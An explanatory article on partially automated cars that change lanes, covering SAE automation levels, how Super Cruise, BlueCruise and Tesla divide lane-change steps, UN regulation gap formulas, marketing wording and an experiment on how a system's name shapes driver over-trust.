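# Cars that change lanes themselves: partial driving automation, driver over-trust and what drivers attend to

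## What is partial driving automation, and what is left for the driver?

Partial driving automation is driver assistance that continuously steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises and stays responsible. General Motors (GM) sells it as Super Cruise, Ford as BlueCruise and Tesla as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Many of the cars that have it can also change lanes, in some cases without the driver touching the indicator. The driver has to keep watching the road throughout, even though the car does most of the physical work. Research on how well people do this has focused far more on driving within a lane than on changing lanes.

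### From cruise control to Level 2

Ordinary cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, regardless of traffic. Adaptive cruise control adds sensors that measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. It slows the car when the gap shrinks and returns to the set speed when the lane clears. Lane centering uses a camera to find the lane markings and makes small, constant steering corrections to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Buyers easily mistake it for lane keeping assistance, which only nudges the car back when it is about to drift out of its lane.

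Engineers and regulators classify these features using a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International, a professional association of engineers, publishes the standard. The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination.

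A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs part of this task on a sustained basis and responds to what happens around the car. Ordinary cruise control is therefore Level 0, as are lane keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking, which step in only briefly. Adaptive cruise control or lane centering alone is Level 1. Using both together is Level 2, or partial driving automation.

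GM's *Super Cruise 101* (2025) gives instructions in the same order. The driver first turns on adaptive cruise control and takes both feet off the pedals. A white symbol appears once the car is on a compatible road and the other conditions are met, including visible lane markings and an attentive driver. The driver then presses a button and can let go of the steering wheel when a light on it turns green. Ford likewise describes BlueCruise as building on adaptive cruise control and lane centering.

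People often misunderstand two things about the SAE scale. A level describes whichever feature is running, so one car can go from Level 0 to Level 2 and back within a minute. A level also describes the role that the manufacturer designed for the driver, whatever the driver does. In SAE International's example, someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. SAE International tells people in a public chart, printed in its *SAE Update* (2022), that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

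### Who must watch the road

The most useful dividing line on the scale is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the human to the system.

| Level | What the system does while it is on | Who watches the road | Who deals with a situation the system cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Gives warnings or brief interventions at most | Driver | Driver |
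| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | System | The person in the driver's seat, after a request from the system |
| 4, high driving automation | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | System | System, by stopping safely if it must |
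| 5, full driving automation | Performs the whole driving task wherever a human driver could | System | System, by stopping safely if it must |

Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must remain available to drive. SAE International (2021) states this duty in its chart: "When the feature requests, you must drive." SAE calls this state receptivity and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without having watched it beforehand. A Level 2 driver may not stop watching and should not wait for an alert before reacting.

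The difference is clearest when something breaks. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fault stops a Level 1 steering feature from detecting lane markings. The feature displays a message and switches off at the same moment, so the driver has to steer immediately. In the matching Level 3 example, a radar sensor fails, and the system prompts the person to take over but keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. Under the standard, a passing lapse is not a system failure if it comes from the known limits of the design. A Level 1 or 2 system can therefore miss something and give no warning while working as its makers intended.

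International vehicle rules make the same distinction. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and was issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries apply. Under the regulation, such a system assists the driver but never replaces them, and the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. Only an automated driving system may allow the driver to stop attending to the driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, gives lay readers a shorter test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

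How closely the driver must watch the road does not depend on how many manoeuvres the car can perform. Tesla's page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists lane changes, left and right turns and the choice of forks along a route, then adds that these features do not replace the driver, who must watch the road throughout the journey. One of SAE International's examples of Level 3 is a feature that works only in dense traffic on a motorway. It can do far less than Tesla's system, but the person using it need not watch the road until the system alerts them to take over.

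### Hands-on, hands-off and eyes-off

Most buyers never see the SAE levels. They hear about hands and eyes instead, and three arrangements are easy to confuse.

In a hands-on system, the car steers but the driver must keep hold of the wheel. Tesla's Model S owner's manual, for example, tells drivers to keep their hands on the steering yoke or wheel while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is running. A hands-off system, which manufacturers usually advertise as "hands-free", allows the driver to let go of the wheel but still requires them to watch the road. Super Cruise and BlueCruise are hands-off systems, and both use a camera facing the driver to check that the driver is watching. Ford calls its reminder to watch the road "a non-negotiable safety guardrail". In an eyes-off system, the driver may look away while the system is on.

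Hands-on and hands-off systems are both Level 2, and the driver has the same duty to watch the road in each. Taking the hands off the wheel changes only the driver's posture and perhaps how quickly the driver can grab the wheel. Going from hands-off to eyes-off is a much larger step because the car takes over watching the road. InsideEVs (2025) reported that this step would take Super Cruise from Level 2 to Level 3.

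GM has sold Super Cruise, a hands-off system, since 2017 and has announced an eyes-off system. According to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), by August 2026 nearly 750,000 enabled vehicles were on the road, across more than 20 models in North America, and they had covered more than a billion miles with the system on. GM includes the service for three years and then charges from $39.99 a month, so the vehicle count only roughly indicates how many people use it. Ford's BlueCruise has a larger fleet. In January 2026, Ford's *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (2026) put the worldwide total at 1.22 million equipped vehicles, over half a million of them added in 2025.

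GM plans to introduce eyes-off driving "as early as 2028", depending on development and validation. It would start on highways with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV, and drivers could look away only on compatible roads in compatible conditions. In October 2026 the company said it would extend the feature to its pickup trucks and other large SUVs but gave no date, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). Only a few manufacturers, including Mercedes-Benz, have introduced eyes-off systems so far, typically for low speeds and small areas, according to the same article. An industry analyst told St. John and Householder (2026), in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, that several other manufacturers are also aiming for 2028.

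The companies hope to sell drivers free time. In Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025), GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, spoke of catching up on work or watching a favourite show. Doing either in a Super Cruise car on sale today would be misuse. GM presents the eyes-off system as the next version of Super Cruise, so one car may soon let drivers look away from the road while another with the same brand name requires them to watch it.

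### Trust, over-trust, complacency and disengagement

Four words recur in discussions of what goes wrong between drivers and these systems, and people often use them loosely.

Trust is a driver's willingness to rely on a system because they expect it to work. A driver trusts adaptive cruise control if, after watching it slow smoothly behind other cars all week, they let it do so without holding a foot over the brake. There is nothing wrong with that, and no one would use the feature otherwise. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to want trust. "But if customers don't trust it, it won't stick," a GM product manager says of eyes-off driving in *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM* (Harber, 2026).

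Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can reliably do. If the same driver has learned on straight roads to trust the car to keep its distance, trusting it just as much on a sharp bend would be over-trust, because its sensors may lose sight of the vehicle in front. UNECE considers over-trust a safety risk that grows as systems improve, because drivers become more likely to expect the system always to work and may even mistake it for fully automated driving.

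Automation complacency is the behaviour of checking a system less often than its failure rate warrants. After months without a problem, a driver who used to look up from the radio every second or so may look up only every three or four seconds, even though the system has become no more dependable. Tesla's release notes for a 2026 software version, as reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.10*, contain the instruction "Do not become complacent."

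Driver disengagement is a lapse in the driver's attention or readiness to act. Falling asleep is the obvious case. More often, a driver has their eyes on the road but is mentally rehearsing a job interview and does not notice the brake lights ahead. UNECE uses the term more narrowly, for the system's finding that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan, decide and step in. It acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task. Engineers also say that a system "disengages" when it turns off, but this is a system switch-off and may happen while the driver is fully alert.

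Over-trust and disengagement often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A tired driver can disengage while completely distrusting the car, and a driver who believes the system is infallible may still check the mirrors out of habit. A questionnaire about trust therefore doesn't measure where drivers look.

### The supervisor's task

In the SAE standard, supervising means monitoring the feature's performance, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. In practice, the driver has to notice a problem, understand it and act in time.

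SAE International gives the example of a driver who sees that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. This correction can fail at any step. A driver looking at a phone does not see the gap shrinking. Another sees it but over-trusts the car, assumes it is just braking late, and waits. A third knows they need to brake but has both feet tucked under the seat, so cannot do it immediately. At 110 km/h a car travels about 30 metres per second, so a driver who hesitates for two seconds covers about 60 metres before responding.

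Supervising does not require watching the road without a break. The standard acknowledges that people driving without automation look away briefly to read signs or tune a radio and still drive competently. But a supervisor is at a disadvantage compared with someone steering by hand, who feels the effect of every correction and knows what the car is about to do because they decide it. The supervisor has to work out what the car is about to do from its movements and judge whether that is right, usually when nothing is wrong.

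While the car stays in its lane, the driver can see much of what can go wrong through the windscreen, such as a slower vehicle, a sharp bend or roadworks. In a lane change, the hazard often comes from beside or behind. For example, a car travelling at 110 km/h may begin to pull out around a lorry while another car approaches from behind in the next lane at 150 km/h. If the second car is 50 metres back, it will draw level in about four and a half seconds. The driver of the first car may be alert, with hands near the wheel and eyes on the lorry, and still not know the second car is there. GM says Super Cruise checks the blind spots before a lane change that the driver has signalled, but the driver remains responsible for catching whatever that check misses. To do this, the driver has to make a check glance (a look at a mirror, at the next lane or over the shoulder) before the car moves across.

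## What kinds of lane change can a car make, and who does what in each?

A lane change involves seven steps. When a car is stuck behind a lorry, for example, the driver or the car decides that moving out is worthwhile, chooses a gap in the next lane, and checks beside and behind for anyone who is in that gap or will soon reach it. The driver or the car then signals, steers across and settles in the middle of the new lane. The seventh step, aborting the change, may become necessary at any point.

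People driving by hand run these steps together, often choosing a gap and checking it with one look in the mirror. Carmakers can separate the steps and give some or all of them to the car, which produces five kinds of lane change. In an assisted manual lane change, the driver decides and steers, and the car only warns or gives a corrective nudge. In a driver-initiated lane change, the driver orders the change, usually with the indicator, and the car steers. In a driver-confirmed lane change, the car proposes the change and waits for the driver to agree. In a system-initiated lane change, the car decides and steers without the driver's approval, but the driver must still supervise. In a fully automated lane change, an automated driving system does everything and no driver has to supervise.

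| Step | Assisted manual | Driver-initiated | Driver-confirmed | System-initiated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to move | Driver | Driver | Car proposes, driver agrees | Car | Car |
| Choosing a gap | Driver | Car | Car | Car | Car |
| Checking beside and behind | Driver, with warnings from the car | Car and driver | Car and driver | Car and driver | Car |
| Signalling | Driver | Driver, by giving the order | Driver or car, depending on the design | Car | Car |
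| Steering | Driver | Car | Car | Car | Car |
| Aborting if needed | Driver | Car or driver | Car or driver | Car or driver | Car |
| Settling in the new lane | Driver | Car | Car | Car | Car |
| **Who must supervise** | Driver, who is driving | Driver | Driver | Driver | No one |

When the car and the driver both check before a lane change, each has to do the full check. The driver can't check only for what the sensors miss, because nothing in the car shows what they missed.

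The three middle kinds are easiest to tell apart by what the car does if the driver does nothing. A car with a driver-initiated system stays in its lane because nobody has requested a change. One with a driver-confirmed system proposes a change but still stays in its lane, while one with a system-initiated system changes lanes.

Published sources name these features inconsistently. The standards body ISO (2020) uses "partially automated lane change systems" for products that do some or all of the work while the driver initiates and supervises the change. Some researchers write "assisted lane change" for a change that the car steers. "Automatic" is the most ambiguous term. When GM announced in early 2020 that Super Cruise would change lanes, Consumer Reports said it would "change lanes on its own", although the driver then had to start every change.

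### How the car finds a gap

To change lanes, a car needs sensors that face sideways and backwards as well as forwards. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, an article for service technicians about 2021 and 2022 models, describes a camera behind the windscreen that finds the lane markings and a long-range radar that detects other vehicles. On cars that can change lanes, two short-range radars replace the usual side sensors. They provide blind-spot warnings and also let Super Cruise change lanes. According to Consumer Reports, Super Cruise's chief engineer said in 2020 that better rear-facing sensors and new software had made lane changes possible.

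The car also needs to know which lane it is in. Ordinary satellite positioning can identify the road but often can't reliably identify the lane. GM therefore sends out vehicles with lidar, a sensor that measures its surroundings with beams of light, to make detailed maps that customers' cars download. Each car compares the map with what its own sensors detect to work out which lane it is in. The map can also include things a camera would detect only late, such as a lane that ends beyond the next bend.

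Tesla uses cameras for this work. In the *Autosteer* chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers to keep every camera clean and warns that rain and faded lane markings can affect performance.

With this information, the car can search for a gap. It estimates the distance and speed of the vehicles in the next lane and checks whether there will be enough room when it crosses. If there isn't, it waits or cancels the lane change.

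UN Regulation No 79, on steering equipment, sets rules for driver-initiated lane changes that include some protection against sensor failure. In the version from UNECE (2019), a car must be able to detect a vehicle approaching from behind in the adjacent lane at a distance of at least 55 metres, and the test uses a motorcycle, which is harder to detect than a lorry. Each time the driver starts the car, the system may not change lanes until it has detected at least one moving object beyond its declared range. This guards against the system treating the road as empty because a rear sensor has stopped working. The system must also detect when dirt, ice or snow has blocked its sensors.

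### One order through Super Cruise

Lane Change on Demand is GM's driver-initiated lane change. GM's brands now often call it Turn Signal Activated Lane Change, and Cadillac's *Super Cruise* uses that name for cars as far back as the 2021 model year.

Suppose the driver behind the lorry has Super Cruise on, with both hands off the wheel. Buick says the driver must first check that the next lane is clear and that conditions are safe. The driver then moves the indicator lever towards that lane. GMC's *How to Use Super Cruise* warns that the car starts searching for an opening even if the driver does not pull the lever fully, so a careless touch can set it off.

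Super Cruise now displays "Looking for an Opening" and searches for a gap while the indicator gives other drivers time to react. On cars with GM's newer graphics, a grey line appears in the target lane and turns green once the change has begun. The text switches to "Changing Lanes", the car steers across, and another message appears when the change is complete. A driver who pushed the lever all the way then has to release it.

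Super Cruise will not start a lane change if its blind-spot system detects a vehicle alongside, or if it has classified the driver as inattentive and is already prompting them to take control. It does not change lanes while the car is towing a trailer, and a rear bike rack can block the radar and make the feature unavailable. If no gap appears within a certain time, the car cancels the search, alerts the driver and stays in its lane.

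A lane change is harder to abort once the car has started moving across. If Super Cruise loses the lane markings, or another vehicle enters the lane it is heading for, it alerts the driver to take over. According to GM TechLink, the steering-wheel light flashes red, a message appears, and the seat vibrates or a chime sounds. The driver, whose hands may have been in their lap, has to grip the wheel in two of its sensing areas before the system registers that they have taken control. The system also accepts firm steering or pedal inputs, but GM made these overrides harder to trigger so that a knock or a pothole would not set them off.

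Drivers can also cancel a change themselves by steering at any point. Returning the lever to neutral also cancels it, but only early in the movement, according to GMC. A driver who notices a fast car later than that has to take the wheel.

### When Super Cruise starts the change itself

In Automatic Lane Change, the system starts the lane change without an order from the driver. The sensors, messages and movement are the same as when the driver starts it. OnStar's *Super Cruise Question*, a reply to a customer from GM's connected-services division, labels the two features "System Initiated" and "Driver Initiated".

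GMC gives four reasons why the car may start a change:

- It is behind a slower vehicle and can pass.
- Its own lane is about to end.
- Another vehicle needs room to merge, from an entrance ramp or from a lane that is ending.
- The driver has set a destination in the built-in Google Maps and the route requires another lane.

According to OnStar, the last reason applies only from the 2026 model year. The car moves as close to the exit as it can but does not take it, and the driver has to take over if the route leaves the roads that Super Cruise supports.

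Drivers can anticipate some of these changes more easily than others. A driver who has been following a lorry for a minute can guess that the car will pull out. A change to make room for someone on an entrance ramp is harder to anticipate, because the driver may not have noticed the other vehicle. Passing involves two changes, because Super Cruise returns the car to its original lane afterwards. The car controls the timing of both, and the driver has to check one side before the first change and the other side before the second.

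The driver can cancel a lane change by steering or pulling the indicator lever the other way. Drivers can also switch the feature off in the settings and keep only the changes they request themselves.

GMC's instructions for a driver-initiated lane change start with "Ensure the adjacent lane is clear", before the driver touches the lever. The steps for an automatic change include no such check. GMC does tell drivers to stay alert to their surroundings before and during every change, but it doesn't tie this to a specific action. The difference matters for check glances because reaching for the lever gives the driver a natural moment to look. When the car starts the change, the driver has to notice a message and then look before the car crosses the line.

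Consumer Reports noted in February 2020 that Super Cruise always required the driver to start a lane change, whereas Tesla already offered an option without that requirement. GM soon added Automatic Lane Change, in which the car starts the change itself, and GM TechLink described it as available on some of the 2021 and 2022 models. People who have owned two Super Cruise cars may have learned from the first that the car never changes lanes unless the driver asks it to.

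### How rival systems divide the work

Tesla sells three of the five kinds, and a driver can move between two of them by changing one setting.

Tesla's Auto Lane Change is driver-initiated. When Autosteer (Tesla's lane centering) is running, the driver signals and the car moves over one lane. The driver must signal again to move over another. The car must detect no vehicle in its blind spot, but Tesla tells drivers always to make their own visual checks, whatever the car has detected. Halfway across, the car must also detect the far edge of the new lane. If it can't, it returns to its original lane. Super Cruise asks the driver to take over when lane markings are missing, so drivers who switch between the two systems have to expect different responses when a lane change goes wrong.

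Navigate on Autosteer works on motorways and proposes lane changes to follow the route or pass slower traffic. By default, these changes are driver-confirmed. The driver agrees by signalling, and a chime reminds them if they haven't done so within three seconds. Tesla's *Navigate on Autosteer*, from the Model X manual, explains that drivers can turn off a setting called Require Lane Change Confirmation. The car then signals, checks for vehicles and changes lanes without waiting for the driver to agree, which makes the changes system-initiated. Drivers can also choose to have no chime or vibration announce them. The manual warns that "Lane changes can occur quickly and suddenly."

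According to Tesla's Model S manual, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lanes without asking the driver to confirm. The driver can still order a change with the indicator, or stop one by cancelling the indicator or steering. Otherwise, the driver mainly influences how often the car changes lanes by choosing a speed profile. "Chill" keeps to slower lanes and changes as little as possible, "Hurry" changes more often and "Mad Max" more often still. The car keeps the chosen profile for later journeys, so a driver may be supervising lane changes based on a setting they chose weeks earlier.

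Ford's BlueCruise progressed similarly across software versions. Ford's *Software Update 7.0.0*, a notice to owners of the F-150 Lightning pickup, describes version 1.4, in which the driver orders a change with the indicator and the car may also suggest one in slow traffic. Version 1.5 added system-initiated changes. According to Ford, the car gives a sound and a visual prompt before it moves, along with a reason, such as slower traffic ahead. It then changes lanes unless the driver taps the indicator the opposite way or holds the wheel still. In Ford's internal testing, version 1.5 automated up to 45% of the lane changes on an average drive, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those changes needed correcting.

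The reason Ford's system displays for a lane change helps the driver supervise it. A driver who reads that the car is moving out for slower traffic can look ahead and check whether there is any. But a prompt that requires no response can't show whether the driver has read it or looked in the mirror.

BMW's Highway Assistant, introduced with the 5 Series in 2023, can propose a lane change, which the driver can confirm by glancing at the exterior mirror. In China, XPeng has offered Navigation Guided Pilot since 2021. It changes lanes on motorways to overtake and to follow the route while the driver supervises, as in the American systems.

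### The UN definitions

UNECE separates two things in UN Regulation No 171 that drivers would usually both call a lane change. The lane change procedure is the whole sequence:

1. The indicator comes on.
2. The car moves sideways towards the lane boundary.
3. It carries out the lane change manoeuvre.
4. It resumes a stable position in the lane.
5. The indicator goes off.

The lane change manoeuvre starts when the front tyre nearest the lane marking crosses the marking's outside edge, and ends when the rear wheels have fully crossed it. A car that signals, drifts towards the line and then returns to the middle of its lane has begun a lane change procedure without starting the manoeuvre.

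Both definitions cover only what someone outside the car could observe. They leave out deciding, choosing a gap and checking, which the regulation covers elsewhere, according to who starts the change. A driver-initiated manoeuvre needs an explicit command that the system has not asked for. By that test, a lane change in BlueCruise 1.4 is driver-confirmed if the car suggested it first and driver-initiated if it did not. For a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system needs a justifiable reason to propose the change and must not carry it out if the driver fails to respond. For a system-initiated one, the system must give the driver enough notice to react, at least three seconds where possible. The original text left most of the remaining rules for system-initiated changes blank, and later amendments address them.

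Regulation 79 is narrower and predates most of these features. It sorts automated steering into lettered categories, with category C covering driver-initiated lane changes. The amendments in UNECE (2018) leave out categories D and E, which correspond to driver-confirmed and system-initiated changes, until specific provisions are written for them. Regulation 171 was meant to fill that gap.

Under the older regulation, the car may begin to drift towards the line no sooner than one second after the driver signals. A tyre may reach the line only between three and five seconds after the signal, and a passenger car must then finish crossing in less than five seconds. The driver must be holding the wheel, or the system must cancel the change. Regulation 171 also generally requires three seconds of signalling, but it allows less where national traffic law permits it and other road users still get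 enough notice.

Three seconds is also roughly how long a driver has for a last check glance between the first flash of the indicator and the moment the car starts to cross the line. A car closing at 40 km/h gains 33 metres in that time, so one that is 50 metres back when the tyre reaches the line was 83 metres back when the signal began.

### How large must the gap be?

Regulation 79 contains a formula for the smallest acceptable distance to a vehicle coming up from behind in the target lane. The system has to call off the change if the vehicle is closer than this when the manoeuvre is due to start:

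**minimum gap = closing speed × 0.4 s + (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + own speed × 1 s**

Closing speed is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, in metres per second. Each term accounts for one part of what happens after the car pulls out.

The first term is how much the gap shrinks, at the full closing speed, in the 0.4 seconds before the driver behind brakes. That driver then slows at 3 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The second term is how much the gap shrinks during this braking, until the two speeds match. The third term is the gap that must remain at that point, which is the distance the lane-changing car covers in one second.

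Take a car at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, with another approaching at 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s. The closing speed is 8.33 m/s.

- Before braking: 8.33 × 0.4 = 3.3 m
- While braking: 8.33² ÷ 6 = 11.6 m
- Remaining gap: 27.8 × 1 = 27.8 m

The total is 42.7 metres. Nearly two-thirds of that is the one-second gap left at the end, which is shorter than the two seconds drivers in many countries are advised to keep.

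A reaction time of 0.4 seconds looks too short for a human. Regulation 171 keeps the same limits on braking and on the remaining gap but makes the reason for the figure clearer. A system may use 0.4 seconds only if it detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second while its own car was drifting towards the line. That gives the driver behind time to notice the drift. Otherwise the system must allow 1.4 seconds, which raises the minimum gap in the example from 43 to 51 metres.

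When the rear sensors detect no vehicle, one may still be approaching from beyond their range. Regulation 171 therefore requires the system to assume that a vehicle is at the limit of its detection range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. Regulation 79 achieves a similar result by setting a minimum speed for lane changes. For a system that can detect only the required 55 metres, that minimum is about 85 km/h, because at lower speeds an undetected car approaching at 130 km/h would be closing too fast. The system may still change lanes below the minimum if it has detected a vehicle in the next lane and the formula shows that the gap is large enough.

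The formula in Regulation 79 has a weakness on fast roads, because it uses a speed of at most 130 km/h for any approaching vehicle. If the lane-changing car is doing 110 km/h and the one behind is doing 150 km/h, as can happen on a German motorway without a speed limit, the formula gives a minimum distance of 38 metres, but would give 56 with the true speed. If the second car is 50 metres back, the system may pull out, and the driver behind has to brake at about 4 m/s² rather than 3 to keep the one-second gap. Regulation 171 has no such cap for a vehicle that the system has detected, so a car approved under it should wait.

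These figures are not exact thresholds for every car. An amendment in force since January 2022 introduced a tolerance for such situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs's amendment history. The United States does not apply the UN regulations, so they do not bind Super Cruise or BlueCruise there. The formula also covers only a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane. It leaves out a car two lanes over that moves into the same gap at the same moment, and in partial driving automation the driver may have to spot that car.

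### The same movement with a different duty

A system-initiated lane change and a fully automated one can be indistinguishable from the driver's seat. In both, the car signals and changes lanes without any action from the driver, who can't tell from the movement alone whether they were supposed to be checking it.

Level 2 and Level 3 systems differ in what their makers have to provide for when something goes wrong. ISO (2026) has published a standard for lane changes by Level 3 motorway systems. Its tests check whether the system assesses the gap properly and how it reacts when the person in the driver's seat overrides or cancels a change. For Level 2, UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171 that a system may not fully follow traffic rules when it proposes or starts a manoeuvre, because the rules are complex and vary between countries. It relies on the driver's continued involvement to make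 up for this. Tesla likewise warns that Navigate on Autosteer may fail to detect stationary objects or lanes reserved for buses, bicycles and the like.

Drivers can't see this division of responsibility when a lane change goes well. If a car makes 200 changes and the lane is clear every time, its driver sees what a passenger in a fully automated car would see, and learns little about what happens when a motorcycle is in the blind spot. In a driver-initiated change, moving the lever at least reminds drivers that the decision was theirs. A system-initiated change removes that reminder, even though the driver's duty is the same.

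If a car has both partial driving automation and an automated driving system, Regulation 171 requires carmakers to display their status so that drivers can tell the two apart unambiguously. GM's planned eyes-off version of Super Cruise will need such a display in any car that also offers partial automation. When the car begins to change lanes, the driver will have to tell from a symbol or a coloured light whether to check the mirror.

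## What does "it changes lanes for you" lead drivers to expect?

The sentence "it changes lanes for you" describes the car as doing everything. A buyer can't learn from it who checks that the next lane is free, or who is responsible if it isn't. A salesperson could also use it to describe any lane change in which the car steers, whether the driver initiates the change or it is fully automated.

"For you" is also ambiguous. When a bank pays a bill for a customer, the customer doesn't expect to watch the payment go through. A buyer who reads "for you" this way will assume that the car also checks the lane, since checking is part of changing lanes. An electric drill turns screws for its user, but nobody takes that to mean they can look away. Partial driving automation is comparable only to the drill. For a driver-initiated change, "you check the lane and signal, and the car steers across" would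 be more complete, but it is a weaker selling point because it starts with work for the driver.

### Sales copy and small print

Carmakers' own copy often has the same gap. On an undated Canadian sales page for Super Cruise, OnStar tells drivers that once they signal, the system "finds a clear spot" and changes lanes "without any further action needed from you". It also invites them to "sit back and relax". The requirement to pay attention and keep their eyes on the road appears only further down the page, in an answer to a common question. Drivers may not need to do anything more to operate the car, but Buick's instructions for the same kind of lane change list verifying that the next lane is clear as the driver's first step.

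In its launch text for BlueCruise 1.2, reprinted in THISDAY's *Ford Bluecruise Adds Hands-free Lane Changing, Tech to Ease Road-Sharing* (2022), Ford promised that the system "will perform a hands-free lane change" when the driver taps the indicator, and said it could help people move through motorway traffic "with more confidence". In a 2025 notice about version 1.4, Ford wrote that the system would change lanes "when the path is clear", beside a disclaimer that BlueCruise does not replace the driver's attention or judgment. Ford is much more specific on an undated help page, where it tells drivers to check their blind spots and the speed and distance of other vehicles, "as with any lane change".

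The phrase "when the path is clear" can mislead a careful reader. The start of a lane change shows only that the sensors detected nothing in the way, but a driver who takes the phrase literally can conclude that the path is clear and that a check glance is unnecessary.

GM has varied how it describes lane changes that the car starts itself. When it announced Automatic Lane Change in July 2021, GM said the technology could indicate when a lane change was "optimal" and "initiate the maneuver". OnStar is more guarded in its answers to owners' questions, saying that the feature "can steer the vehicle to perform a single lane change" under certain conditions. In August 2026, GM wrote that knowing the exact lane allows "more intelligent lane changes", and stated the driver's duty to pay attention in both the main text and footnotes. Words such as "optimal" and "intelligent" imply that the car has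 good judgment about when to move, but the driver is supposed to check that judgment.

Neither company hides the driver's duty, but the usual reminder is too general for this manoeuvre. A driver who takes "keep your eyes on the road" literally will look straight ahead throughout the lane change, when the danger is a car coming up from behind in the next lane. The Buick instructions and Ford's help page deal with this, but owners have to look for them. Defending itself in 2026, Ford wrote that it had built the whole BlueCruise interface to help drivers understand their responsibilities at any given moment, with a blue display and a prominent text message. The blue display shows that the system is on, but it doesn't tell the driver to look over a shoulder.

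### One car under two names

The best evidence that emphasis alone can shift expectations comes from an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity funded largely by motoring clubs. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers from the Washington area who had never driven a car with partial driving automation. All 90 learned about and then drove the same 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise. The researchers covered the badges and never mentioned the real name.

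Half the participants were told the system was called DriveAssist, in material that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called AutonoDrive, in material that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. In each half, 15 people read a printed guide, 15 watched a video and 15 sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on a motorway.

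The researchers adapted both versions from Cadillac's own guide and brochure. The DriveAssist guide showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, and the AutonoDrive guide showed one smiling with hands behind the head. AutonoDrive's video narrator sounded energetic but read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Its text described a feeling "like you're riding on rails". Both versions included the important safety information and told participants that the system responded only to vehicles in front.

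Participants filled in a questionnaire after this training. They then drove about 50 kilometres on a quiet toll road outside Washington, with a researcher in the passenger seat, and answered many of the same questions again. Cameras recorded where they kept their hands and feet.

The two groups hardly differed in their understanding of the driver's role, but they differed more in their beliefs about the system. Of the 90 participants, 88 correctly answered that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to act.

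| Share of participants, in per cent | DriveAssist, before driving | AutonoDrive, before driving | DriveAssist, after driving | AutonoDrive, after driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the system to avoid a car alongside that starts moving into their lane | 4 | 42 | 18 | 49 |
| Expected it to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in and leaves a very small gap | 40 | 67 | 71 | 82 |
| Expected it to slow for a tight curve when the set speed is too high | 27 | 56 | 62 | 67 |
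| Expected it to cope with changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle | 7 | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| More willing to eat while driving with the system than without it | 27 | 65 | 40 | 73 |
| More willing to hold a phone conversation with the handset in hand | 13 | 45 | 22 | 45 |

The first row is the most striking. Before driving, about 19 of the 45 AutonoDrive participants expected the system to act if the car alongside began to steer into them, compared with about 2 of 45 in the other group. That version of Super Cruise could not do this, because it did not steer in response to vehicles beside it, including those trying to enter its lane.

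AutonoDrive participants were more confident on all eight collision questions, and significantly so on 7 of 18 questions about ordinary driving situations. With so many questions, and tests for a difference in only one direction, a few of the weaker results may be due to chance, but the difference between 42% and 4% is unlikely to be.

After the drive, 84% of DriveAssist participants knew that the system did not detect and respond to vehicles at its sides, compared with 44% of AutonoDrive participants. More than half of the AutonoDrive group therefore thought the car watched the areas that a driver checks before changing lanes, despite training to the contrary.

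The framing also affected what people did. Over the recorded stretches of the drive, AutonoDrive participants had both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 77% and 54% for DriveAssist participants. The gap in hand position was widest near the start, at 81% against 61%, when participants knew little about the system beyond what they had just been told.

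The results are less clear for what happened when the system suddenly handed back control at the end of its mapped road. More AutonoDrive participants took over five seconds to grasp the wheel (23% against 6%), but the researchers' main test, which counted how many took over four seconds, showed no significant effect of the framing. The researcher in the car often told slow participants to take the wheel, which shortened the longest times. Some participants may also have waited because the expert beside them seemed unconcerned.

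### How much is in the name?

The design cannot isolate the effect of the name because, as Singer and Jenness acknowledge, each group received a name, a set of phrases, a picture and a tone of voice as one package. The study also had no neutral version, so the AutonoDrive material may have raised expectations, the DriveAssist material may have lowered them, or both.

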